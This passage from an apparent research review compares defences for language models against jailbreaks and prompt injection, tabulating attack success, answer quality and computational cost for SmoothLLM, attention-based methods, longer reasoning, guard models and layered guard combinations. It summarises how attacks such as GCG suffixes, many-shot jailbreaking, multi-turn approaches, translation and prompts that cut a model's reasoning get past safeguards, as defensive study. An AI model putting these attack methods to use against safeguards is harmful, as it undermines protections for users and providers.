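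The adaptive test excluded SmoothLLM because its random changes and its vote are not differentiable, so GCG cannot compute gradients through them. This is an obstacle for standard GCG, but an attacker can still adapt by using a differentiable approximation or a random search that needs no gradients. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), Alexander Robey describes an adaptive GCG attack on SmoothLLM with ten copies, which was no stronger than the ordinary attack. Chen and colleagues later had more success with an improved GCG, which obtained answers in about a third of cases on other models. Neither result can replace a test of both defences on the same model with the same attack budget.

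### Protection compared with computation

Hou and colleagues say they followed the original settings for SmoothLLM, but do not report the number of copies. The public code of Robey and colleagues uses ten by default. The table below assumes ten copies and a keyword judge. The added operations are calculated for 600 tokens of context, and the attack success rates are in per cent.

| Defence | Transferred attacks | Adaptive attacks, step 20 | Added operations |
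|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 87.4 | – |
| ProAttention, δ = 0.1 | 1.8 | Not tested | 6% |
| ProAttention, δ = 0.3 | 21.8 | 78.6 | 6% |
| ProAttention, δ = 0.5 | 36.4 | 82.4 | 6% |
| SmoothLLM, 5% swaps | 0.9 | Not tested | 900% |
| Both, δ = 0.1 and 1% swaps | 0.9 | Not tested | About 960% |

By this estimate, SmoothLLM added about 150 times as many operations as ProAttention did and stopped one more attack. Combining them takes slightly more computation than SmoothLLM alone because every copy passes through the slower attention layers.

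The results show that changing only the attention mechanism can stop nearly all GCG suffixes prepared on the unmodified model. This takes far fewer extra operations than smoothing, even if SmoothLLM used only two copies, which would add 100%. The results do not show that ProAttention is as robust as SmoothLLM against an attacker who knows the defence, or that it leaves the model equally useful.

They also don't show that users would wait less. Hou and colleagues give no running time for Vicuna, and on BERT the measured time rose much more than the operation count. SmoothLLM can run its copies in parallel, which adds little delay on an idle machine. An inefficient implementation of ProAttention could therefore take longer to finish an answer than ten parallel SmoothLLM copies, despite using much less computation.

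### Later comparisons on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Vicuna experiments or repeated them on a newer model. The closest later comparison is the 2025 study by Hu and colleagues, which tested Attention Sharpening alongside SmoothLLM with 20 copies. It improves on the Vicuna experiments by judging answers with a trained classifier instead of a phrase search, and by measuring answer quality on 805 harmless prompts.

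They collected prompts from four attacks on 100 AdvBench requests and kept only the prompts that had worked on the undefended models. The attacks were GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. The quality columns show how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. All figures are in per cent.

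| Model | Attack success, sharpening | Attack success, SmoothLLM | Quality, undefended | Quality, sharpening | Quality, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75 | 64 | 79.5 | 78.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53 | 26 | 79.1 | 76.0 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 9 | 86.8 | 84.4 | 67.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 | 17 | 87.1 | 84.4 | 71.7 |

SmoothLLM stopped more attacks than sharpening on all four models but always gave worse answers. Hu and colleagues write that sharpening "significantly outperforms SmoothLLM", which is true of answer quality and computation but not of attack success.

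The attack success rates differ because the researchers tried swapping only 12.5%, 25% or 50% of characters when they tuned SmoothLLM to match sharpening, and even 12.5% was too strong. In the Vicuna test, swapping 5% was enough to defend against transferred GCG suffixes, although it would probably have stopped fewer of the attacks written in ordinary language.

The study also included Token Highlighter, an earlier defence by the same researchers. It uses gradients to find the tokens that do most to make the model comply, then shrinks their embeddings. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time on average, slightly less often than with sharpening, and answer quality was slightly higher at 82.9%. Token Highlighter needs only about one extra forward pass and one backward pass, but by the researchers' count, computing gradients roughly doubles the memory required. They counted passes for all three defences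 but did not time them.

Sharpening held up better than ProAttention when GCG attacked the defended model directly. GCG's average success rate across the four models was 42% without sharpening, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Most of the improvement came from the more vulnerable models. On Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 63% to 11%, while on Llama 3.1 it fell from 11% to 9%. The lower temperature also reduced answer quality. As in the Vicuna experiments, the adaptive test did not include SmoothLLM.

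In another experiment in the study, Hu and colleagues increased SmoothLLM's noise in steps and measured how much of the models' attention went to the harmful request during GCG attacks. As the noise increased, attention to the request rose and fewer attacks succeeded. Smoothing might work partly by restoring this attention, or the noise might simply break the attack's suffix, with attention returning to the request as a side effect. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not change attention independently of the noise.

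Smoothing can also take place inside the model. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes RESTA, which adds random noise to the embeddings in several copies of a prompt. It combines the copies' predictions for each token instead of voting on complete answers, and only for the opening of the answer. On Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, RESTA balanced attack resistance and answer quality better than SmoothLLM did. The researchers call these results an initial proof of concept.

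Smoothing only the start of the answer could save much of the computation. With a 200-token prompt, a 400-token answer and ten copies, the model would process about 2,600 tokens if RESTA smoothed the first 20 tokens of the answer, compared with 6,000 for SmoothLLM and 600 without a defence. But RESTA needs access to the embeddings, so a customer who can only send prompts cannot use it.

Disrupt-and-Rectify smoothing is newer than SmoothLLM, and Lin and colleagues report that it defends effectively against established and adaptive attacks. Nobody appears to have compared ProAttention with it.

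## Experiments that vary how much computation a defence spends

The comparisons so far test each defence at one or a few levels of computation. Other experiments vary that level and keep the model and attacks the same, which shows how much protection each extra run or token adds.

### SmoothLLM with more copies

In 2023, Robey and colleagues prepared GCG suffixes on undefended Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B and then gave the same prompts to SmoothLLM. They varied the number of copies N from 2 to 10 and the share of altered characters q from 5% to 20%, and averaged five trials. A phrase search decided which answers counted as jailbreaks. With two copies and q at 10%, the attack success rates in per cent were:

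| | Undefended | Insertions | Swaps | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0 | 19.1 | 13.9 | 39.8 |
| Llama 2 | 52.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |

Most of this gain comes from the noise, which needs no extra query, although Robey and colleagues present it as the robustness gained from one extra query. Because a tie counts as safe, an attack must survive in both copies to succeed. If it survives in one copy with probability p, it survives in both with probability p². For Vicuna with swaps, p² averaged 13.9% across prompts, so p averaged at most √0.139, or 37%. A single altered copy would therefore have cut the success rate from 98% to 37% or less, with the same computation as an undefended run. The second copy accounts for at most 23 of the 84 percentage points gained on Vicuna, and at most 15 of the 49 gained on Llama 2.

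With swaps and more than six copies, the attack success rate was below 1% on both models. Going from two copies to eight thus lowered the rate by at most 14 percentage points on Vicuna and three on Llama 2, and adding more copies could lower it by less than one further point.

The effect on ordinary-language attacks was weaker. In a separate test with ten copies and q at 5%, Robey and colleagues also tried a perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text. It needs a language model to read the prompt once and generates nothing. The attack success rates in per cent were:

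| | PAIR, undefended | PAIR, filter | PAIR, SmoothLLM | GCG, undefended | GCG, filter | GCG, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82 | 81 | 47 | 58 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 | 15 | 12 | 34 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 43 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Generating ten full answers gave no protection against GCG beyond what the filter provided. It helped a good deal against PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4, but using even more copies would not stop attacks that survive in most copies. Only more noise, or a different kind of noise, can stop those attacks.

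Extra copies had a clearer effect on answer quality. PIQA is a set of questions about everyday physical situations, each with two possible answers. With q at 5%, accuracy in per cent was:

| | Undefended | N = 2 | N = 6 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, swaps | 76.7 | 55.1 | 59.1 | 62.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 2, patches | 76.7 | 58.0 | 64.4 | 67.0 | 70.3 |
| Vicuna, swaps | 77.4 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
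| Vicuna, patches | 77.4 | 60.2 | 62.4 | 68.7 | 71.9 |

Robey and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% as modest. Guessing would score 50%, so Llama 2 lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing even in this best case. With two copies and swaps, it lost four fifths of that advantage. The best case uses patches, which protect least against GCG, so the low attack success rates and the good accuracy come from different settings.

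The improvement from 10 to 20 copies may not carry over to a chatbot. Voting helps when there are two fixed options, but SmoothLLM answers an open question with the reply to one randomly chosen altered copy, and more copies do not improve that reply. Extra copies also did not help on OpenBookQA, a science test with four fixed options, where 5% noise reduced both models' accuracy from about 33% to between 23% and 29%, close to guessing.

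### The defender's calls and the attacker's

GCG makes 256,000 model calls to find one attack suffix. Robey and colleagues estimate that this is five to six orders of magnitude more than SmoothLLM makes per prompt, but with ten copies the ratio is 25,600, or between four and five orders of magnitude. The gap in running time is smaller. GCG takes about 90 minutes on an A100 to find a suffix, and Vicuna can produce about 1,300 defended answers in that time.

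The defender spends computation on every request, whereas an attacker computes a suffix once and can reuse or share it. In Robey and colleagues' tests, suffixes prepared on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 in 28.7% of cases, on Google's PaLM 2 in 24.9% and on GPT-4 in 5.6%.

Newer attacks also take much less computation to create. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports averages of 7.9, 9.5 and 11.7 calls per successful jailbreak for three recent methods, about as many as SmoothLLM makes to answer one prompt when it uses ten copies. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that an attack that repeatedly refines its prompts had 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 at the first step. The most effective attack on the newer Fable 5.1 did not refine its prompts.

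Attacks written by people can be reused too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models and needed about 31 attempts per success. Injections that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models in 44% to 81% of cases.

### Letting a model reason for longer

A developer can let a reasoning model write more intermediate text before its answer. Doing so is a run-time defence that needs no altered copies of the prompt and no second model. It also tends to improve ordinary answers, whereas SmoothLLM makes them worse.

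OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied the reasoning effort of two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In the main test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage written by the attacker. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct result, or multiply it by seven. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour, some gave another language model up to 25 attempts, and some optimised the embeddings directly with gradients.

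For an attack of a given strength, the success rate generally fell as the model reasoned longer, in many cases towards zero. The same happened in most settings when the attacker planted instructions on a web page. Zaremba and colleagues also combined a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks with 60 harmful requests. They scored the worst tenth of the replies to each request, and this score improved almost steadily as the model used more computation.

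Longer reasoning did not help when the attacker was a language model free to reword the harmful requests, which succeeded within a few attempts at every level of effort. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes more to the judge than to the model, because a reworded request often asked only for general information that OpenAI's policies allow. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it cannot settle what an ambiguous rule forbids. Most jailbreaks exploit this ambiguity, so the arithmetic results probably overstate the benefit of longer reasoning against them.

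Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of effort without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts per level, then tried each prompt on the other four levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Reused prompts that succeeded (%) | 36 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

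The highest level doubled the number of attempts that testers needed, but the three middle levels barely differed. The figures for reused prompts probably exaggerate the benefit, because level 1 was tested only on prompts that had beaten higher levels. Level 5 was tested only on prompts that had beaten lower levels, and those prompts may have been weaker.

Zaremba and colleagues also found that an attacker could use a prompt to make o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview. At every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. In some of these, the model seemed to be stuck in an unproductive loop.

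### Later results on longer reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, and either cut the reasoning off at the budget or inserted the word "Wait" to prolong it. As the budget grew, the share of injected instructions that QwQ 32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its resistance to prompts that try to extract a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. But the models' refusal rates on plainly harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3 8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

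Those results count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning text instead, longer reasoning made every result worse. R1-Qwen 14B kept injected instructions out of its reasoning in about 90% of cases at 100 tokens and in less than 20% at 16,000. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20% to 40%. Their explanation is that each token carries some small risk p of being harmful, so the chance of at least one harmful token in L tokens is

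1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each token carries a constant risk of one in 10,000, the cumulative risk is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. A provider can hide the reasoning from users, but this does not help if the model can use tools while it reasons. In a simulation of this, Phi-4-reasoning's resistance to unsafe tool calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

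Newer models have not shown a consistent benefit from more reasoning. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a language model trained to write prompt injections attacked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. With one attempt, it succeeded in 19.4% of cases at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, it succeeded in 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%. Nine extra attempts therefore raised the success rate by at least 26 percentage points, while moving from low to high effort lowered it by less than 5. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) reports jailbreak success rates on GPT-5 of 14% with minimal reasoning, 23% with low and 0% with medium.

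Reasoning can also make a model easier to attack. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), switching on reasoning made Alibaba's Qwen-Flash more vulnerable to injections in nearly all settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that a very long stretch of harmless reasoning can weaken the internal signal that leads a model to refuse.

### Combining run-time computation with training

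In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for some of these differences. They argue that extra computation helps only if the model can still follow its instructions under attack, and that training on attacked inputs gives it this ability. They started from the OpenAI study's finding that maximum reasoning reduced the success rate of attacks using images with altered pixels only from 46% to 39%.

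They tested the idea on three versions of LLaVA, an open model that reads images. One had no training against attacks, one had a little and one had a lot. An attacker with full access altered an image step by step until the model gave a wrong answer. The defence was an instruction to trust a written description over the image, and repeating the instruction used more computation. The table shows how many steps the attacker needed:

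| Training against attacks | No instruction | Once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

The same few dozen extra tokens added one step for the untrained model and 38 for the heavily trained one. A second test, with 200 images altered in advance, gave less clear results. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 6.5 points without the training, 9.5 with light training and 11 with heavy training. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but with 200 images the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 points could easily be chance. Both tests used image recognition, so the pattern may not hold for jailbreaks.

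Training can also make the run-time computation itself more efficient. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saffron-1*, defended Llama 3 8B against attackers who write the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue. The defence keeps several partial answers in play and extends the ones that a safety model scores as safest. Ordinarily the safety model has to read every possible continuation separately. Qiu and colleagues retrained it to score all possible next tokens in one pass. The number of partial answers, or search width, sets the amount of computation:

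| Search width | Undefended | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success (%) | 89.7 | 82.7 | 74.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 49.7 | 38.2 | 33.6 |

Reaching a success rate of about 40% took 60 trillion operations, compared with 190 trillion for the best alternative, which writes many complete answers and picks the safest. With the same amount of computation, more elaborate searches did worse than this simple alternative because they called the safety model so often. The comparison of operations apparently used only 32 prompts, so the threefold difference is approximate.

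Even 60 trillion operations is dozens of times as many as an undefended run needs, because Qiu and colleagues limited answers to 32 tokens. They judged answer quality from selected replies to harmful requests, which cannot show whether users with harmless requests would get worse answers.

### Models that stop at an earlier layer

Some models can save computation by producing a token before all their layers have run. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) studied how this affects jailbreaks. They used Balcony, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains one extra layer as an exit module at each chosen stopping point. Balcony is designed to save computation, so any protection against jailbreaks is a side effect.

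They gave Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, which both have 32 layers, exits after layers 15, 18 and 21. They then ran GCG for 150 steps against each exit separately, on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and 50 from HarmBench, another standard set. The results for Llama 3, with accuracy averaged over six ordinary multiple-choice tests, were:

| Exit | Layers run, including the exit module | HarmBench success (%) | AdvBench success (%) | Accuracy (%) |
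|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 49 |
| Layer 18 | 19 | 12 | 0 | 58 |
| Layer 21 | 22 | 12 | 12 | 62 |
| Full model | 32 | 28 | 28 | 71 |

Halving the number of layers cut the attack success rate by at least 24 points, but also lowered accuracy by 22 points. On Llama 2, the earliest exit reduced the success rate from 44% to 36% on HarmBench and from 54% to 46% on AdvBench. Each difference is four requests out of 50, too few to rule out chance. Llama 2's accuracy fell by only eight points.

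One plausible reason for the contrast is that Llama 3's early exit is less capable. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 62% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. A model that understands less may be worse at following a harmful request. But lost knowledge cannot fully explain the contrast, because the exit after layer 18 still scored 61% on MMLU and resisted most attacks.

Optimising GCG suffixes was also harder for Llama 3's early exit, and a search longer than 150 steps might have found more that worked. Najmuldeen and Mousavi tested only GCG and always used a fixed exit. They leave to future work the case where the exit is chosen separately for each request, as a real service might do.

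### What the last unit of computation buys

The table compares an early and a late increase in computation for several of these defences. The gains are reductions in attack success, except in the last row, which shows how many more steps the attacker needed. The tests differ too much to compare the rows.

| Defence and test | Early increase | Gain | Late increase | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM with swaps, GCG on Vicuna | 1 to 2 copies | Up to 23 points | 8 to 10 copies | Under 1 point |
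| Saffron-1, search width | 1 to 2 | 8.5 points | 32 to 64 | 4.6 points |
| Reasoning effort, o1-preview, reused prompts | Level 1 to 2 | 6 points | Level 4 to 5 | 1 point |
| Reasoning effort, GPT-5.6-Terra, ten attempts | Low to medium | 3.4 points | Medium to high | 1.4 points |
| Repeated instruction, heavily trained LLaVA | None to once | 25.4 steps | Three to five times | 5.7 steps |

SmoothLLM levels off early against GCG because almost no successful attacks remain. Saffron-1 was still improving at the largest width tested, and gained about eight points per doubling on average. But each doubling adds twice as much computation as the one before. Going from 32 to 64 added 32 partial answers and gained about 0.14 points for each.

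Longer reasoning has the same problem. QwQ's 40-point gain against prompt injection took a 160-fold increase in the reasoning budget, or about 5.5 points per doubling. The last doubling alone adds 8,000 tokens, which would cost 32 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. That is nearly twice the 17.6 cents for a complete SmoothLLM answer with ten copies in the earlier example. SmoothLLM's copies can run in parallel, but reasoning tokens are generated one after another, so the extra 8,000 would add about half a minute to the wait on the idle machine from the first section. On plainly harmful requests, they would have led to almost no additional refusals.

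## Benchmarks that measure many defences under one protocol

Most results so far come from tests of one or two defences on models and attacks the researchers chose themselves. A benchmark runs many defences on the same models, with the same prompts and the same judge, so their costs are easier to compare. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested eleven defences on six small open models and measured harmful answers, over-refusal, task accuracy and inference cost together.

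### What SmoothLLM adds to each request

Zhang and colleagues measured cost on requests from Open Assistant, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. They measured accuracy with several tests, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B. Self-Defend makes the model check whether a request is harmful before answering it. A self-reminder is an added instruction to answer responsibly.

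| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds | Energy (joules) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67 | 504 | 12.5 | 3,005 | 0.81 |
| Self-reminder | 108 | 455 | 11.3 | 2,768 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard | 789 | 502 | 12.4 | 2,988 | 0.81 |
| Perplexity filter | 77 | 544 | 13.4 | 3,265 | 0.81 |
| Self-Defend | 214 | 532 | 13.5 | 3,259 | 0.81 |
| SmoothLLM | 404 | 3,016 | 75.2 | 17,883 | 0.55 |

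SmoothLLM raised both time and energy by about 500%. On all six models, time rose to between 5.8 and 6.1 times the undefended level, and the number of output tokens rose by a similar factor. This suggests that SmoothLLM ran about six generations per request, one after another. Running them in parallel, as in the original SmoothLLM tests, would remove most of the added delay without reducing the number of tokens.

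Llama Guard multiplied the input tokens by twelve without noticeably increasing the response time, because a model processes input much faster than it generates output. Zhang and colleagues say that it and SmoothLLM have the largest overhead, but at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, Llama Guard's extra tokens would cost 0.6 cents per request and SmoothLLM's 10.3 cents. A real guard model would cost less because it is much smaller than Fable.

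SmoothLLM also reduced GSM8K accuracy from 0.55 to 0.44 on Mistral 7B and from 0.80 to 0.72 on Qwen2 7B. On multiple-choice questions about law and health, the same three models lost at most two points. This is probably because a random character can change a number in a mathematics problem, and therefore the correct answer, while a few typing errors don't change the answer to a law question.

### Refusing ordinary requests

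Zhang and colleagues measured harm with the unsafe questions in XSTest, which pairs them with harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The table gives averages over the six models, in per cent, and counts only full refusals, because the partial-refusal figures seem to include full refusals for some models but not for others.

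| | Unsafe questions answered | Ordinary requests refused | Harmless questions with alarming words refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| SmoothLLM | 16.9 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| Perplexity filter | 17.6 | 43.8 | 16.5 |
| Self-Defend | 2.3 | 26.7 | 43.3 |

The unsafe questions were plain requests, not jailbreaks. They contained no suffix for SmoothLLM to disrupt or for the perplexity filter to detect, so both defences had little effect, as expected. The first column shows how often each defence stops plain unsafe requests, which is little evidence of how well it would stop an attacker.

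Self-Defend stopped by far the most unsafe questions, but its side effects varied widely between models. It refused 4% of ordinary requests on Llama and 68% on Mistral, where GSM8K accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.01. Having the model paraphrase each request before answering it raised the share of unsafe questions answered from 18.5% to 26.2% on average, and from 7.5% to 31.5% on Llama. This is a reason to doubt the weakest component of Semantic Smoothing, which also has the model rewrite requests, although that method adds a vote.

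In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the perplexity filter refused about 44% of ordinary requests and hardly reduced harmful answers. These results make it hard to accept their claim that rule-based defences such as this filter are often the safest default for general-purpose assistants. They recommend such defences because the filter requires little computation and left GSM8K and multiple-choice scores unchanged. But exam questions are tidy text to which a language model assigns high probability. Messages from real users are often short, informal or oddly formatted, so a filter that blocks improbable text may block them too.

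The filter's cost figures are also puzzling. If 43% of requests to Llama had received a short refusal, the average answer should have shrunk from 504 tokens to about 290, but it grew to 544. Perhaps Zhang and colleagues left refused requests out of the cost measurement or used a different threshold for it. A smaller discrepancy is that they report using 1,000 ordinary requests, but the refusal rates move in steps of about 0.4 points, which suggests about 250.

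### Five defences against real jailbreaks

Xu and colleagues, whose survey sorted 20 defences by when they need computation, also tested five of them against thirteen jailbreak attacks. Their framework, Security Cube, has three measures for a defence. If α is the attack success rate without the defence and α_d the rate with it, then

defence success rate = (α − α_d) ÷ α

change in utility = performance with the defence − performance without it

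overhead = cost with the defence − cost without it

Overhead is calculated separately for tokens, seconds and memory. The attacks were run with 200 harmful goals from HarmBench on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o and Llama Guard judged the answers, and human reviewers settled disagreements. The averages below cover the thirteen attacks and are calculated from the published results.

| Defence | How it works | Defence success, Mistral (%) | Defence success, Llama 3 (%) | Extra tokens | Extra memory (GB) | Extra seconds |
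|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Retrained weights | 71 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Self-reminder | Added instruction | 31 | 91 | 87 | 0 | 1.36 |
| Llama Guard | Classifies the prompt | 69 | 58 | 636 | 15.3 | 0.82 |
| Hidden State Guard | Classifies a model's internal activations | 88 | 92 | 298 | 5.9 | 3.23 |
| Aligner | Second model rewrites the answer | 45 | 39 | 2,279 | 5.9 | 29.68 |

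Xu and colleagues conclude that filters placed before the model work best and add little overhead. Hidden State Guard's protection supports this, but circuit breakers, which change only the model's weights, did slightly better than Llama Guard on Mistral and clearly better on Llama 3. They also used no extra memory and added a quarter as much time, so they were the better of the two for a developer who has the weights. Circuit breakers don't change the number of operations per token, so the 0.21 seconds they added must come from longer answers or variation between runs.

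Hidden State Guard needs a pass of a separate 7-billion-parameter model, so it takes more compute than a probe on the main model, which would use activations that the model computes anyway. It also had two clear weaknesses. Against ActorBreaker, which approaches the harmful subject over several turns, its success was 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama 3. Against MultiJail, which translates the request into other languages, its success was 20% on Mistral and 49% on Llama 3.

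The defence success rate can rank results misleadingly. On Llama 3, circuit breakers cut the success rate of best-of-N, an attack that keeps submitting randomly altered versions of a request, from 11% to 1%, for a defence success rate of 91%. On Mistral, they cut PAIR's success rate from about 80% to 43%, for a defence success rate of only 47%, although they stopped nearly four times as many attacks per hundred attempts as they did against best-of-N on Llama 3.

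Xu and colleagues measured utility with questions on logic, arithmetic, probability, calculus, advanced mathematics and American football. The reminder and the two guards barely affected accuracy. Circuit breakers lowered it slightly, and Aligner lowered it more because its rewriting sometimes spoiled correct answers. None of these questions sounds dangerous, so a guard that refused every question about medicines or computer security would still score well. Hidden State Guard's high success could therefore come with over-refusal that the test cannot detect.

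### Combining defences at different stages

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) measures how well defences work together. It starts with nineteen attacks and fifteen defences that need no access to the weights, and sorts the defences into three stages: guards that check the prompt, changes to the prompt, and guards that check the answer. When a system combines several guards, it blocks a request if any guard flags the prompt or the answer.

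Only the defences that did least harm to answer quality were tested against five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Quality is how often a judge model picks the system's answer over a reference answer, adjusted for length. The times are for ordinary requests to Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 chip.

| Configuration | Reduction in attack success (%) | Change in quality (%) | Added parameters (billions) | Added seconds |
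|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 19.2 | −8.9 | 7 | – |
| Self-reminder | 18.1 | −6.7 | 0 | −0.51 |
| Prompt Guard | 54.0 | −0.8 | 0.09 | – |
| Prompt Guard and WildGuard on the prompt | 86.7 | −9.6 | 7.1 | −0.02 |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard on the answer | 83.7 | −7.4 | 15.0 | +0.13 |
| Prompt Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard on the prompt, Llama Guard and WildGuard on the answer | 94.6 | −7.8 | 35.1 | +0.48 |
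| The same four guards, a self-reminder and GuardReasoner | 97.4 | −9.2 | 43.1 | +2.16 |

Combinations work because the guards miss different attacks. Prompt Guard, a classifier with only 86 million parameters, stopped every attempt by two of the five attacks. It did not reduce the success rate of ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and embeds it in another task, such as completing code. The perplexity filter reduced the success rate of DSN, a suffix attack, from 93% to 1% on Vicuna, but gave no protection against the other four attacks.

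The guards' losses in quality overlap. Adding Prompt Guard to gpt-oss-safeguard raised the reduction in attack success from 70% to 82% but raised the loss in quality only from 6.7% to 7.0%. The last additions helped much less. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. When Luo and Han added it to the four guards, without the reminder, the reduction in attack success rose by 1.3 points and the delay by 2.1 seconds.

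The guards add little delay but a lot of computation. Together, the four guards have more than four times as many parameters as the model they protect. At two operations per parameter per token, even the two guards that check the answer need about 18 trillion operations to read a 200-token prompt and a 400-token answer. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 9.6 trillion to process the same text. The model and these two guards together need about as much computation as running the model three times, as SmoothLLM would with three copies. The measured delay is only 0.13 seconds because each guard mostly reads, and writes only a short verdict.

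Luo and Han also included SmoothLLM, with 10% insertions, but did not test it against attacks. For those tests they kept the four single prompt changes with the best answer quality. The worst of those four reduced quality by 16.3%, so SmoothLLM must have reduced it by at least as much.

Luo and Han repeated the test with three combinations of defences on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using HarmBench's goals. The largest combination cut attack success by 100% and 96% respectively, and the pair that checks the prompt cut it by 90% and 85%. Without a defence, neither model refused any of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding questions. With the largest combination they refused about 8%, and with the pair only 1.2%. But the pair lowered the quality of ordinary answers the most, by 6.3% and 10.1%, so a low refusal rate on XSTest does not show that ordinary users are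 unaffected.

None of the attacks targeted a particular defence. Luo and Han chose them for their success against undefended models and acknowledge that this selection may miss attacks built to get past specific guards.

### One attempt and many

An attacker who fails can try again, and the same prompt may work later because the models sample their answers at random. Luo and Han therefore count a harmful goal as reached if any attempt within a fixed number of queries succeeds. They also report the average for a single run.

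The difference is largest for SeqBreak, which hides the harmful request in a list of questions or a game. One run tries each of its three templates once, and the full budget allows twelve runs, or 36 queries. Success rates on Vicuna, in per cent, were:

| | One run | Full budget |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 52 | 100 |
| Llama Guard on the answer | 35 | 97 |
| WildGuard on the answer | 16 | 65 |
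| Prompt Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard on the prompt | 1 | 6 |

Security Cube's formula puts Llama Guard's success against this attack at 32% for one run and 3% for the full budget. If the attack had the same 35% chance of reaching every goal in each run, twelve independent runs would reach 99.5% of goals, close to the observed 97%. Llama Guard therefore seems to have delayed the attack on most goals instead of blocking it.

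For the three prompt guards, the same calculation with the unrounded rate of 1.4% predicts that the attack would succeed on 16% of goals, but it succeeded on only 6%. The guards' failures must be concentrated in a few goals, so repeating the attack on the others adds few successes. Two defences with the same single-run attack success rate could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist a persistent attacker.

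### Faulty clocks and judges

Small experiments can make a defence appear to save time when it adds time. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested attacks on seven open models and four defences on two of them. With a self-reminder, Mistral 7B took 3.4 seconds per prompt instead of 4.2, and Llama 3.1 8B took 2.4 instead of 3.1. The reminder lengthens the prompt, so it can reduce the computation per answer only if the answers get shorter.

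Niloy and Rahaman attribute the difference to the order of the runs. They timed each condition in a single sequence, and a model often responds slowly at first, while the server loads weights and prepares memory, so whichever condition runs first looks slow. They also timed attack prompts, and the reminder led to more refusals, so shorter answers may explain part of the gap. Without token counts, nobody can separate the two causes.

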